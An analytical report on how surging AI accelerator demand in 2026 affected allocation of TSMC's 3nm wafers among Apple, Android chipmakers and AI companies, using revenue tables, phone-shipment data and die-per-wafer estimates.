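Wei has rejected the idea that TSMC depends on a few large customers. In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research suggested that TSMC's top five customers had become more important to it than ever. Wei answered that this didn't concern him and that AI had brought in many new players. He didn't say who they were or how many wafers they got.

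### Apple's weakening influence

Apple is the best test of these accounts because it used to have priority on TSMC's newest processes. In a January 2026 study, Kundojjala and colleagues estimated that Apple's annual spending at TSMC rose from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025. Apple's share of TSMC's revenue rose from 9% in 2014 to a peak of 25%, then fell to 20% in 2025. Apple had bought more than half of the early output of every new process since the 20nm generation of 2014.

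Apple's share fell because other customers grew faster. A 25% share is worth more than $24 billion only if TSMC's annual revenue is above $96 billion, which first happened in 2025. So Apple was spending more at TSMC than ever while its share of revenue was falling, as one would expect if TSMC were growing with AI rather than turning Apple away.

The study's forecasts were less encouraging for Apple. Kundojjala and colleagues expected Apple to take 48% of the N2 generation, which would make N2 the first new process in a decade that Apple didn't dominate. They also expected Nvidia to use more N3 wafers than Apple by the fourth quarter of 2027. MacRumors covered the study under a gloomy headline, *Rise of AI Is Corroding Apple's Influence Over TSMC* (2026), but also reported that SemiAnalysis expected Apple to recover.

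SemiAnalysis attributed the 48% to the technology. Its figure for N2 includes A16, a later version that delivers power through the back of the chip. That design suits the big, hot processors in data centres, and the firm expected phone chips to skip A16. TSMC is designing the next generation, A14, for both phones and data centres, and SemiAnalysis expected Apple to take 67% of it. Kundojjala and colleagues therefore rejected the view that AI had permanently displaced Apple. TSMC did choose to develop A16 mainly for data centres, but that is a decision about products, not about which orders to fill.

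The January forecast for N3 is hard to reconcile with the one from March. If AI takes 86% of N3 in 2027, all the non-AI customers together, including Apple, get about 350,000 to 390,000 wafers. Nvidia would pass that total with a sixth of the AI wafers, so it would overtake Apple long before the end of 2027. Perhaps Kundojjala and colleagues meant only that this would happen by then at the latest. Otherwise SemiAnalysis must have raised its AI forecast a lot in two months, which would again suggest that much of the AI demand came late.

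Chen reported in DIGITIMES in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity. This is evidence against the idea that TSMC simply puts AI chips first, but it is weaker evidence about N3 because the report also covers N2.

Chen also reported that TSMC was changing its allocation plans because major customers had altered their orders and companies had changed how they arranged chipmaking and packaging. Amazon, Chen reported, had increased its tape-outs (finished designs sent to the factory), and its chip unit, Annapurna Labs, received more 3nm capacity. This fits Wei's account quite well, since Amazon had more designs to make before it got more wafers. But it's unclear whether those wafers came from new capacity or from another customer, and Chen's sources were anonymous.

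### Price as a way of rationing

TSMC could have avoided much of this argument by raising N3 prices until demand matched supply, so that the wafers went to the customers who valued them most.

Signs in June conflicted about whether it was doing so. On 4 June, Wei told shareholders that he would keep prices stable, Morales (2026) reported for Tom's Hardware in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time before…'*. Eight days later TechNode, drawing on a story from the Chinese site Icsmart, cited industry insiders who said that TSMC was planning to raise 3nm prices again in the second half of the year, by up to 15%. "Up to" suggests that some customers would pay less than the full increase.

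TSMC doesn't appear to have confirmed the 15% increase, though it would be consistent with Wei's statements on the earnings calls. In April he said that TSMC doesn't change its prices "dramatically" because it regards customers as partners. In July he said that customers couldn't survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase and that he didn't want to squeeze them out of the market. But a 15% increase would break the promise that Morales reported. In October, Wei described pricing as flexible, varying by technology and place of production, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

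TSMC's published figures imply that its 3nm revenue rose by about 34% in the second quarter of 2026 and 28% in the third. The larger rise came before the reported price increase could have started, so the third-quarter rise isn't good evidence that TSMC raised prices.

Even if the price increase happened, it was probably too small to ration N3. A 15% increase on the $20,000 wafer price that Epoch AI assumed is $3,000. Spread over 65 large AI dies, that is about $46 each, or roughly $150 if only the flawless dies were usable. Either amount is trivial for an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. A 100-square-millimetre phone chip would cost about $5 more. A phone company would notice that when memory was also getting more expensive, but it probably wouldn't abandon N3 over it.

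Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said in July that analysts assumed demand for 3nm and newer processes was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap "very big". If demand was 40% above supply, a price increase would have to cut demand by almost 30% to close the gap. A 15% increase could do that only if demand fell by about 2% for every 1% rise in price, and AI companies are unlikely to be that sensitive to wafer prices.

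TSMC probably had room to charge much more. Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs). TSMC's margin was 67.7% in the second quarter, and with the same costs it would have needed prices about 2.3 times as high to reach 86%. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources thought TSMC was becoming more open about its bargaining power by October.

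Wei's restraint on prices is probably the best argument that TSMC isn't simply serving the richest customers. In an auction, AI companies could outbid phone companies for almost every N3 wafer, whereas lower prices let phone companies afford some. But lower prices also leave demand above supply, so TSMC has to choose which customers get wafers, whether or not it calls that favouritism.

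## Whether phone and PC chips are pushed off 3nm or leaving for 2nm

Phone and PC companies' share of N3 is falling. Some may want wafers they can't get, because N3 is scarce and TSMC charges less than AI companies would pay. But they may also be leaving by choice, because their next chips were due to move to N2. AI customers get the wafers in both cases, but phone and PC companies would lose sales only if they couldn't get the wafers they wanted.

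SemiAnalysis thinks the shortage is pushing phone and PC chips off 3nm and speeding up moves to 2nm that were already planned. Chiam and colleagues expected that companies without enough N3 wafers would either sell their existing products for longer or go straight to N2. Products that stayed on N3 would probably be short of wafers. In its headline, The Decoder mentioned only the displacement, with AI chips "pushing everything else off".

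If AI chips have pushed a company off N3, it has unfilled orders for N3 chips and is probably losing sales. A company moving to N2 on schedule has a finished N2 design and orders fewer N3 wafers because it wants N2 wafers instead. TSMC's revenue figures and its customers' statements give some evidence about which was more common in 2026.

### The planned move to N2

Chip companies choose a process years before a chip goes on sale. Wei said in January, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), that TSMC now starts working with customers at least two to three years ahead. Companies whose N2 chips went on sale in late 2026 therefore chose N2 in 2023 or 2024, when N3 itself was new and Apple was its main customer, so the 2026 shortage can't have caused that choice.

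A late switch is also difficult because N2 uses a different kind of transistor. On N3 the current runs through upright fins, while on N2 it runs through thin stacked sheets with the gate wrapped around them. So a designer can't reuse an N3 layout on N2 and has to redo much of the work.

Apple had the clearest plan to move to N2 because, as Kundojjala and colleagues wrote, its product releases follow TSMC's process schedule. Two months before SemiAnalysis's article on the N3 shortage, they forecast that Apple would take 48% of N2. In April, Wei said that N2 had strong demand from both phone and AI customers, according to TSMC's transcript.

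The shortage could speed up the move to N2. A company with an N2 chip already in production could put it in cheaper models sooner than planned, or stop selling an N3 product early. It could also cancel an N3 chip still in early design and wait for N2. The first two changes might take less than a year, but a company with no N2 design would need much longer, so most of the effect should come in 2027 and 2028 rather than 2026.

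Keeping an old product on sale reduces the need for N3 wafers only if its chip uses an older process. A phone maker that sells a phone with an N3 chip for an extra year still needs N3 wafers. N5 chips avoid that problem, but TSMC was converting some N5 tools to N3.

Moving to N2 didn't guarantee supply either. AMD was using it for the compute tiles of its MI400 accelerator, and Chen reported in September that both N2 and N3 were in short supply. A phone company that failed to get N3 wafers might find AI companies ahead of it in the queue for N2.

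### TSMC's revenue by process and by platform

Every quarter, TSMC publishes each process's share of wafer revenue and each platform's share of total revenue. The figures below for the third quarter of 2025 come from a press release by TSMC (2025) and StatementDog's transcript of the earnings call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Those for the next three quarters come from TSMC's own call transcripts. The latest come from an article by 黃 (2026) on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. The dollar amounts for HPC and phones are each platform's share multiplied by total revenue.

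| Quarter | Total revenue | N2 | N3 | N5 | N7 | HPC | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.1bn | – | 23% | 37% | 14% | 57% ($18.9bn) | 30% ($9.9bn) |
| Q4 2025 | $33.7bn | – | 28% | 35% | 14% | 55% ($18.5bn) | 32% ($10.8bn) |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9bn | – | 25% | 36% | 13% | 61% ($21.9bn) | 26% ($9.3bn) |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2bn | 3% | 30% | 33% | 11% | 66% ($26.5bn) | 22% ($8.8bn) |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7bn | 8% | 33% | 28% | 10% | 68% ($31.8bn) | 21% ($9.8bn) |

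TSMC earned almost nothing from N2 in the process's first two quarters of volume production. In both quarters, the revenue shares of N3, N5 and N7 add up exactly to the total it gave for all its advanced processes.

Growth elsewhere, mainly in HPC, caused about three points of the four-point fall in phones' share of revenue between the first and second quarters of 2026. The share fell from 26% to 22%, but phone revenue fell only from about $9.3 billion to $8.8 billion, while HPC revenue rose from about $21.9 billion to $26.5 billion. If phone revenue had fallen by the same amount and all other revenue had stayed flat, the phone share would have been 25%.

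Phone revenue also depends on the season. It rose in the second half of 2025, fell in the first half of 2026 and rose again in the third quarter, so it is fairer to compare the same quarter in each year. Phones brought in about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $9.8 billion a year later, a difference small enough to come from rounding. Over the same year HPC revenue grew by 68%. **TSMC's phone business didn't shrink in dollars, even though its share of revenue fell by nearly a third.**

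Based on the quarterly figures, AI appears to have taken over N3 in the second quarter of 2026. In the first quarter, N3 revenue fell by about 5%. Phone revenue also fell while HPC revenue rose strongly, so N3 probably still depended a lot on phones. In the second quarter, phone revenue fell again, but N3 revenue rose by about 34%. Revenue from cars and connected devices was too small to account for the increase. Unless phone companies moved a lot of chips from older processes to N3 that quarter, almost all the growth came from HPC customers.

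N2 could have taken over much of the phone business by the third quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed that quarter's fall in TSMC's gross margin to increased N2 shipments. TSMC doesn't disclose N2's revenue, but Epoch AI's counts of N3 wafers in late 2025, at its assumed price of $20,000 each, imply that wafers account for about 86% of TSMC's revenue. N2's 8% of wafer revenue would then be about $3.2 billion.

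If phone companies bought all the N2 wafers, their spending on N3 and older processes fell by a third, from $9.9 billion to about $6.6 billion. If they bought half, it fell by about 17%. If they bought none, it hardly changed. Given Kundojjala and colleagues' forecast for Apple, phone companies are more likely to have bought half the wafers than none, although some of Apple's N2 chips may be for Macs.

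These figures alone don't show whether phone and PC chips are being pushed off N3 or leaving for N2. TSMC doesn't publish how much of N3's revenue comes from phones, PCs or AI chips, so the table doesn't show when a phone company moves from N3 to N2. Even if that split were public, it wouldn't show whether a company wanted to leave N3 or couldn't get wafers.

HPC revenue is also a poor proxy for AI revenue. It includes PC chips, and Kundojjala and colleagues estimated that Apple's M-series processors for Macs and iPads earned TSMC $4.9 billion in 2025, about 7% of its HPC revenue. Wei said in January that AI accelerators had brought in a "high-teens percent" of TSMC's 2025 revenue, which is about a third of HPC's 58% share. The rest of HPC included processors and networking chips for AI data centres, as well as chips for ordinary servers and PCs. PC companies could therefore lose N3 wafers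 while HPC revenue kept rising.

Revenue is a rough guide to wafer volume too. TSMC's N3 revenue rose about 72% between the first and third quarters of 2026, while TrendForce's capacity figures for 2026 imply growth of only about 20%. Higher prices may explain some of the gap. Timing probably explains some as well, since TSMC said its inventory grew in the first quarter partly because of strong 3nm demand, and it would have sold those wafers later. Phone companies could also have spent the same amount in both years but received fewer wafers, if prices rose or they switched to N2, which costs TSMC more to build.

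### What Apple told investors

Apple gave the best evidence of unmet demand. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Apple couldn't get enough 3nm chips for its iPhones because demand was so strong. Tom's Hardware noted that Apple hadn't issued such a warning in years and linked it to the growth of AI accelerators.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, gave a somewhat different explanation. In remarks that Wccftech quoted, he blamed the availability of the advanced processes that Apple's chips use. He said the supply chain was less flexible than normal, "partly because of our increased demand". He didn't mention AI in that answer.

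The shortage continued into spring. MacRumors' *Apple's Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that a lack of A19 and A19 Pro chips had held back iPhone 17 sales, and that Apple's revenue would have been higher without supply problems. MacRumors added, correctly, that TSMC used the same 3nm process for AI chips, but Cook did not offer that explanation himself.

According to Constellation Research's *Apple Q2 better than expected, but supply chain constraints, memory costs loom*, Cook expected most of the shortages in the June quarter to affect several Mac models. He also said people were buying the Mac mini and Mac Studio to build AI tools. AI was therefore increasing demand for Apple's own N3 chips, even as AI chips competed with them for wafers.

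When an analyst asked on the same call about the supply of processors and memory, Cook said the main constraint was processors made on advanced processes, not memory, according to Creative Strategies' *Apple Q2 FY2026 Earnings Analysis*. Memory was also scarce in 2026 and could have kept Apple from making enough Macs even if it had plenty of processors.

Apple may have ordered too few wafers. TidBITS's *iPhone and Services Drive Apple to Record Q2 2026 Despite Supply Constraints* attributed the Mac shortages to Apple's underestimate of demand for the MacBook Neo, Mac mini and Mac Studio. Something similar could have happened with phones. Chiam and colleagues wrote that Apple and other phone customers had placed orders for 2026 assuming that unit sales would grow by a few per cent. Apple's iPhone revenue grew by 22% in the June quarter, which is far more, although revenue growth isn't the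 same as unit growth.

AI demand may still have contributed to Apple's shortage. Suppose Apple orders enough wafers for 105 phones and customers want 120. In a normal year, TSMC might have enough spare capacity to make chips for the other 15, but in 2026 AI customers were already using that capacity. Apple would then get every wafer it ordered and still lose sales. This explanation fits Cook's remarks about flexibility better than the idea that TSMC gave Apple's existing wafers to Nvidia.

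Apple's warnings became stronger in July. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*, reported "very significant constraints" and a forecast that iPhone revenue growth would slow to a mid-teens percentage in the September quarter. Apple was struggling to get advanced processors for both phones and computers, but it isn't clear whether these were N3 chips. TSMC was quickly increasing N2 production by then, and a company preparing N2 products could have been short of either N3 or N2 chips.

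Apple's total revenue grew by 12% in the September quarter, above its forecast of 9–10%, and iPhone revenue grew by 17.5%, according to *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026). Mac revenue grew by 23.7%. Price rises account for some of this growth, but Apple also sold more Macs in its 2026 financial year than in any previous year.

Apple's recent Macs use N3 processors, so it can't have lost most of its N3 supply. SemiAnalysis's figures for 2026 also include 437,000 N3 wafers for phones, which would yield about 240 million working chips of 100 square millimetres each. Kundojjala and colleagues put the iPhone's usual volume at around 200 million a year. Apple could have sold more in 2026 with extra wafers, but AI chips hadn't pushed it off N3.

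### AMD, Intel and the Android chipmakers

AMD makes both PC processors and AI accelerators. In June, its vice president Matt Ramsay said that "3-nanometer is tight", according to the investment site I/O Fund. His remark confirms the shortage but doesn't identify which products it affected. AMD could have been short of wafers for accelerators, PC chips or both. If it had to choose, it might have cut PC chips to make more accelerators, even if TSMC didn't favour one customer over another.

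I/O Fund also quoted Bill Brennan, chief executive of Credo, which makes chips and cables that connect data-centre equipment. He warned of a possible "real crunch" in 3nm capacity and expected TSMC's large expansion not to help until around 2028. Credo sells to the AI industry, so his concern suggests even AI suppliers weren't guaranteed enough wafers. But neither executive said TSMC had refused an order.

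Intel can also move chips off N3 to its own 18A process, which Kundojjala and colleagues linked to its newer Panther Lake chips. When Intel replaces an N3 chip with one from its own factory, TSMC loses an N3 order without gaining one for N2. That would look like displacement in SemiAnalysis's N3 shares, even if Intel had planned it for years.

Apple could do the same with some Mac chips. Kundojjala and colleagues calculated that moving 20% of the wafers for its basic M-series processor to Intel would be worth $630 million at $18,000 a wafer. That is 35,000 wafers, which implies the processor uses about 175,000 a year in total. They described the move as a possibility rather than a firm plan, and the suitable version of Intel's process wasn't due until late 2026.

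Apple's experience is a poor guide to Qualcomm and MediaTek because Apple's sales were growing fast while the wider phone market was weakening. Qualcomm's and MediaTek's best-known N3 products are processors for expensive Android phones, though MediaTek also uses N3 for some car and PC chips. Both companies might order fewer N3 wafers simply because phone makers wanted fewer chips, without being displaced by AI chips or moving to N2.

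### How much of the 2027 fall N2 could explain

SemiAnalysis's projection implies that non-AI products will use 410,000 to 450,000 fewer N3 wafers in 2027 than the roughly 800,000 they used in 2026. That drop is about as large as the total for phones in 2026, so the planned move of phone chips to 2nm could explain all of it only if nearly every phone chip left N3 within a year. That is unlikely, since older and cheaper models usually stay on an older process.

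PC chips can also leave 3nm, but non-phone chips as a group would probably leave more slowly than phone chips because the group also includes server and car chips. The table assumes the group leaves at half the rate of phone chips. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the remaining products need as many wafers as before.

| Phone wafers leaving N3 on schedule | Other non-AI wafers leaving on schedule | Planned departures | Fall left to explain |
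|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 190,000 | 220,000–260,000 |
| 50% | 25% | 310,000 | 100,000–140,000 |
| 70% | 35% | 430,000 | 0–20,000 |

At the slowest rate, planned moves explain less than half the fall. At the fastest, they explain nearly all of it.

Apple's move to N3 suggests that the faster rates are possible for phones. In 2023 Apple put its first N3 processor only in the Pro iPhones, and the rest of the new range followed a year later. If Apple made the same two-step move to N2, starting in late 2026, most of the wafers for its new iPhones could be on N2 by the second half of 2027. Qualcomm and MediaTek mainly use N3 for their top phone chips, which are normally the first to move to a new process.

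Planned moves to N2 may well therefore explain most of the projected fall for phones. This explanation is weaker for PCs and other products, because Apple was still short of Mac processors in mid-2026 and not every chip has an N2 replacement ready. The wafers left over in the table also include any that phone companies no longer want because sales are weak.

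## How many AI chips weaker phone sales could free up

Chiam and colleagues suggest that phone companies may also give up N3 wafers because they are selling fewer phones. Memory became expensive in 2026 because AI data centres were buying so much of it. They argue that as phone makers raise prices to cover the cost, people will buy fewer phones. Phone companies would then order fewer wafers, and TSMC would use the spare capacity for AI accelerators.

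In March 2026 most of this was a forecast. Phone companies had ordered chips for a year of slight growth, but SemiAnalysis saw signs that sales would instead fall by a low double-digit percentage. Chiam and colleagues wrote that wafer demand "will be cut" as sales weakened. The Decoder reported this as already happening, writing that weak demand "is freeing up wafer capacity that gets redirected to AI accelerators". But Chiam and colleagues hadn't named any phone company that had cut an N3 order, or any AI company that had received its wafers.

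### The two scenarios

SemiAnalysis expected phone chips to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026 and calculated how many chips AI companies could make with some of them.

| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,250 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The last two columns are alternatives, because each wafer can go to either Nvidia or Google. Chiam and colleagues called the 25% case "more extreme", and it is the only one The Decoder mentioned.

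Neither scenario would change the AI industry's supply very much. SemiAnalysis's estimate of a 60% AI share of N3 implies about 1.2 million AI wafers in 2026, so the first scenario adds 2% and the second 9%. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes roughly 55,000 N3 wafers. At that rate, the extra wafers would supply 0.4 gigawatts in the first scenario and 2 in the second. Patel said OpenAI alone was adding more than 4 gigawatts that year. The extra accelerators would also need high-bandwidth memory and packaging, as Chiam and colleagues pointed out.

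### Why a wafer makes only six Rubins

The 25% scenario implies 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs per wafer. The 5% scenario implies 4.6 Rubins per wafer, but its total of 0.1 million Rubins is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2.3 to 6.9. The two scenarios are therefore consistent at about six Rubins per wafer.

Six is surprisingly low. The standard estimate of how many dies fit on a wafer is

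dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S),

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and dies of 800 square millimetres, this gives 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies. Rubin has two large compute dies, so one wafer holds enough of them for 32 GPUs before any losses to defects. That is five times SemiAnalysis's figure.

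Rubin's exact die size makes little difference to the estimate. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each die at around 800 square millimetres. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, call the dies "reticle-sized", meaning as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Patel gave that limit as 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. At that size, a wafer would hold 59 dies, enough for 29 GPUs.

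SemiAnalysis therefore allows about ten large dies' worth of wafer for each Rubin, although the GPU itself has only two compute dies. Some of the rest is probably for the other chips that Nvidia sells with it. According to Chu and colleagues, a Rubin rack has 72 GPUs, 36 Vera processors and 36 NVLink 6 switch chips, so each GPU comes with half a Vera and half a switch chip. Vera's 3nm compute die is also reticle-sized. If the switch chip is as big, each GPU needs three large dies, and a wafer supplies about 21 GPUs.

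Smaller chips may also use 3nm capacity. Each Rubin package has two I/O tiles, which carry data on and off the GPU, according to an earlier SemiAnalysis article. Each rack tray also has two ConnectX-9 network chips for each of its four GPUs. Patel expected the network chips to be on 3nm, but SemiAnalysis doesn't give their areas or say which process the I/O tiles use. To close the gap by themselves, these chips would have to cover as much area as several reticle-sized dies, which seems unlikely.

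Defects could account for the rest, but only on the harsh assumption that Nvidia can't use any die with a defect. An 80% yield on Apple's basic Mac processor implies 0.15 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, about 30% of 800-square-millimetre dies have no defects, so Nvidia would have to make about ten to get three perfect ones, which matches SemiAnalysis's figure.

The match may well be a coincidence, because Nvidia doesn't need perfect dies. Chu and colleagues report that Vera has 91 processor cores but uses only 88, so Nvidia can still sell a chip with a few faulty cores. The 30% is also a minimum, because it assumes a Mac processor yield of exactly 80%, and SemiAnalysis put the yield above that. If 70% of the large dies were usable, a wafer would supply about 15 Rubins with their companion chips, still more than twice SemiAnalysis's figure.

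Patel's rule of thumb suggests the low figure is at least deliberate. At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, 55,000 wafers make 352,000 GPUs, which leaves about 2.8 kilowatts of a gigawatt for each. A Rubin draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts depending on its settings, and the processors, switches and cooling need power too, so 2.8 is reasonable. At 15 per wafer, the same wafers would make 825,000 GPUs, which alone would draw at least 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis evidently uses a similar number of wafers per GPU for both the low figure and the rule of thumb. But both come from the same firm, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

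Companion chips therefore explain only part of the gap. The article gives no breakdown for the TPU either. If a wafer supplied 15 Rubins, the 25% scenario would yield 1.6 million rather than 0.7 million. The larger uncertainty is how many wafers phone companies would give up.

### How far phone sales fell

The phone market shrank in 2026, and forecasters repeatedly underestimated by how much. In December 2025 the research firm Counterpoint expected a fall of 2.1% for the year (MacTech, *Global smartphone shipments in 2026 predicted to shrink 2.1%*, 2025). By February it was forecasting a fall of 12.4% (Priyadarshini, *Smartphone Market Faces Historic 12% Drop in 2026 as Memory Prices Triple*, 2026), and its rival IDC forecast 12.9% (Popal and Jeronimo, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026*, 2026). SemiAnalysis's forecast of a low double-digit fall, published two weeks later,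 was in line with both of those figures.

The first half of the year was better than that. Popal, Scarsella and colleagues (2026) report in *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026 as Global Smartphone Shipments Decline* that shipments fell 4.1% in the first quarter, to 289.7 million phones. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) puts the second-quarter fall at 7.4%, to 276.3 million, while Counterpoint Research's *Q2 2026 Global Smartphone Shipments Slump to Lowest Q2 Level* (2026) puts it at 11%.

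Phone shipments then fell 22% year on year to 255.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was the steepest fall IDC had recorded in any quarter. Counterpoint reported a 20% fall, to the lowest shipments in 14 years, in Singh's *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline* (2026). Omdia also found a 20% fall, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*.

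IDC's figures for the first three quarters add up to 821 million phones, about 11.5% fewer than in the same months of 2025. SemiAnalysis's March forecast was about right for those nine months, but the full year will probably be worse. In July, Counterpoint expected a full-year fall of around 14%, according to Newsquawk's *Global smartphone shipments fell 11% Y/Y in Q2*. By September, IDC expected falls of 16.7% for the year and 27.2% for the second half. Shipments fell 22% in the third quarter, so they would have to fall by roughly a third in the fourth to match IDC's second-half forecast.

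Patel was much gloomier about phone sales on the podcast than his firm had been in its article a day earlier. He said sales might drop from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026. Phone makers had already shipped more than 800 million by the end of September.

### Cheap phones and expensive phones

These totals are weak evidence about N3, because rising memory prices hurt cheap phones far more than expensive ones. By December 2025, higher prices for DRAM (a device's working memory) had raised the cost of parts by about 25% for low-end phones, 15% for mid-range phones and 10% for high-end phones, according to Counterpoint estimates reported by MacTech. By August 2026, memory made up over 65% of the cost of parts in low-end phones, according to IDC.

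An iPhone has more memory than a cheap phone, but its much higher price makes the rise in memory costs easier to absorb. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that the 12 gigabytes of DRAM in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to $150. Flash storage had become more expensive too, and he put the total increase at about $150 for a phone that sells for around $1,000. Apple tends to buy memory on contracts of three months to a year, so price rises reach it later than its competitors. Counterpoint Research found that Apple was the only major phone maker not to raise prices in the second quarter.

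The effect on sales varied by price and brand. IDC counted 173 million phones sold for under $100 in 2025, and shipments in that class fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, according to Omdia figures reported by Semiconductor Today, Apple's shipments were flat and Samsung's fell 5%, while Xiaomi's fell 29% and OPPO's 39%.

On TSMC's April earnings call, an analyst asked Wei whether expensive memory was affecting orders for phone and PC chips. Wei said the market was a little softer, but that high-end phones "continue to do better and this is to TSMC's advantage". He had a commercial interest in reassuring investors, but shipment figures from later in the year support his claim.

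High-end phones are also where most N3 phone chips go, so a collapse in $100 phones frees hardly any N3 wafers.

Higher memory prices could even increase demand for N3 chips. Suppose a cheap phone costs $200 and a premium phone $800, and the rise in memory prices adds $50 to the cheap phone and $100 to the premium one. The premium phone would then cost 3.6 times as much as the cheap one, down from four times. Nabila Popal, an IDC research director, said that buyers were increasingly choosing a premium brand as the price gap narrowed, particularly where they could pay in instalments. Some people who would have bought a phone with an older chip presumably bought one with an N3 chip instead.

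Not every expensive phone did well. Counterpoint reported that some phone makers were selling older models for longer, which could reduce orders for the newest Android processors. IDC reported that Huawei's shipments rose 19.9% in the second quarter. US export controls prevent Huawei from using TSMC's N3, so a Chinese buyer who chose a Huawei over a high-end Xiaomi would have reduced demand for N3.

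Estimates of Apple's shipments also differ. IDC estimated that they rose 14.9% in the second quarter, while Counterpoint's preliminary estimate was 3%. IDC thought some customers were buying early because they feared a price rise, which would leave fewer buyers later in the year. In the September quarter, Apple's iPhone revenue grew 17.5%. If Omdia is right that shipments were flat, almost all of that growth came from more expensive phones, and Apple needed few extra processors. For the whole of 2026, IDC expected iPhone shipments to fall 1.3% and Android shipments to fall 24.3%.

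### How many N3 wafers the slump could free

The difference between Apple and Android matters because Apple probably uses most of the N3 wafers that go into phones. IDC's forecast implies about 250 million iPhones in 2026, slightly more than the 240 million processors that the 437,000 wafers would make. Some iPhones use older chips, and the newest may use N2, so Apple wouldn't need all of the wafers, and three-quarters is a reasonable guess for its share.

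Phone companies had ordered chips for slight growth, so they would have too many wafers even if sales stayed level. If they planned for 3% growth, a 2% fall in sales of N3 phones would free 5% of the wafers. Freeing 25% of the wafers would take a fall of about 23%.

The table starts with the 437,000 wafers and applies several assumptions about phone sales. It uses SemiAnalysis's rate of 6.4 Rubins per wafer and assumes that phone companies cancel every wafer they don't need.

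| Change in phone sales from 2025 | Wafers freed | Share of phone wafers | Extra Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple needs all its wafers; N3 Android phones fall 5% | 8,500 | 2% | 50,000 |
| Apple needs all its wafers; N3 Android phones fall 24.3% | 29,000 | 7% | 190,000 |
| iPhones fall 1.3%; N3 Android phones fall 24.3% | 43,000 | 10% | 270,000 |
| All N3 phones fall 16.7% | 84,000 | 19% | 530,000 |

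The last row assumes that N3 phones followed the rest of the market, which they didn't. The third row is also probably too high, because expensive Android phones held up better than cheap ones. And Apple told investors for much of 2026 that it couldn't get enough advanced processors, so it had little reason to give up wafers. **The likely result is near SemiAnalysis's 5% scenario and well short of its 25% scenario.** That would mean roughly 50,000 to 190,000 extra Rubins, or a few times as many if SemiAnalysis has underestimated how many can be made from a wafer.

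### From weak sales to cancelled wafers

Even these wafers reach AI companies only if phone makers cancel their orders. In October, IDC reported that several phone makers had instead raised their production plans despite poor sales, because they expected components to be even scarcer in 2027. A company that gives up N3 wafers during a shortage may not get them back, so it has a good reason to keep its order and store the chips. Other phone makers did cut production, according to Counterpoint, but those cuts seem to have fallen mostly on cheaper models. Patel's examples on the podcast were Xiaomi and OPPO, which his analysts had seen halve their volumes of low-end and mid-range phones.

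TSMC's phone revenue held steady through the slump, which also suggests there were no large cancellations, although higher prices and the move to N2 could hide some.

Timing also limits the transfer. TSMC can't turn a half-finished phone wafer into a GPU wafer because the circuit pattern is already on it, so a phone company has to cancel before production starts. The AI chips then come out months later. Phone sales only collapsed in the third quarter, so most of the resulting accelerators would arrive in 2027. By then, many phone chips were due to move to N2 anyway. A wafer that Qualcomm cancels because of weak sales can't be freed again when its next processor moves to N2, so adding the two effects together would count some wafers twice.

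If phone companies canceled orders, TSMC would easily find another customer. Patel said that when Google asked for more N3 wafers for its TPUs, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps offer 5–10% more for 2026. Amazon's chip unit did get more by September, though not necessarily wafers that phone companies had given up.

Patel seemed unsure how much more phones could contribute. He told the podcast that expensive memory would probably lead Apple to cut its orders or move to N2 faster. Later in the conversation, he said it was "sort of impossible" for phones and PCs to give up any more resources to AI chips. The second remark was about growth up to 2030, so it doesn't quite contradict the first, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of phones as a release valve, which his firm had published the day before.

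Weaker sales of cheap phones might still help raise N3 output, a possibility SemiAnalysis's scenarios leave out. These phones' chips are made on older processes, some of them at TSMC, which can share capacity among its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. If Xiaomi and OPPO need fewer mid-range chips, TSMC may have more spare machine time on the older lines to use for N3. This could matter more than cancelled N3 orders, since the fall in phone sales was concentrated in these models. But it would be slower, because converting tools takes time and Nvidia's Blackwell chips were still using much of the 5nm capacity.

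## Whether wafers, packaging or memory limits AI chip output

A wafer that a phone company gives up can become AI chips only if the AI company also has packaging and memory for them. Every accelerator needs N3 dies, packaging capacity and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the scarcest of these limits how many accelerators can be finished.

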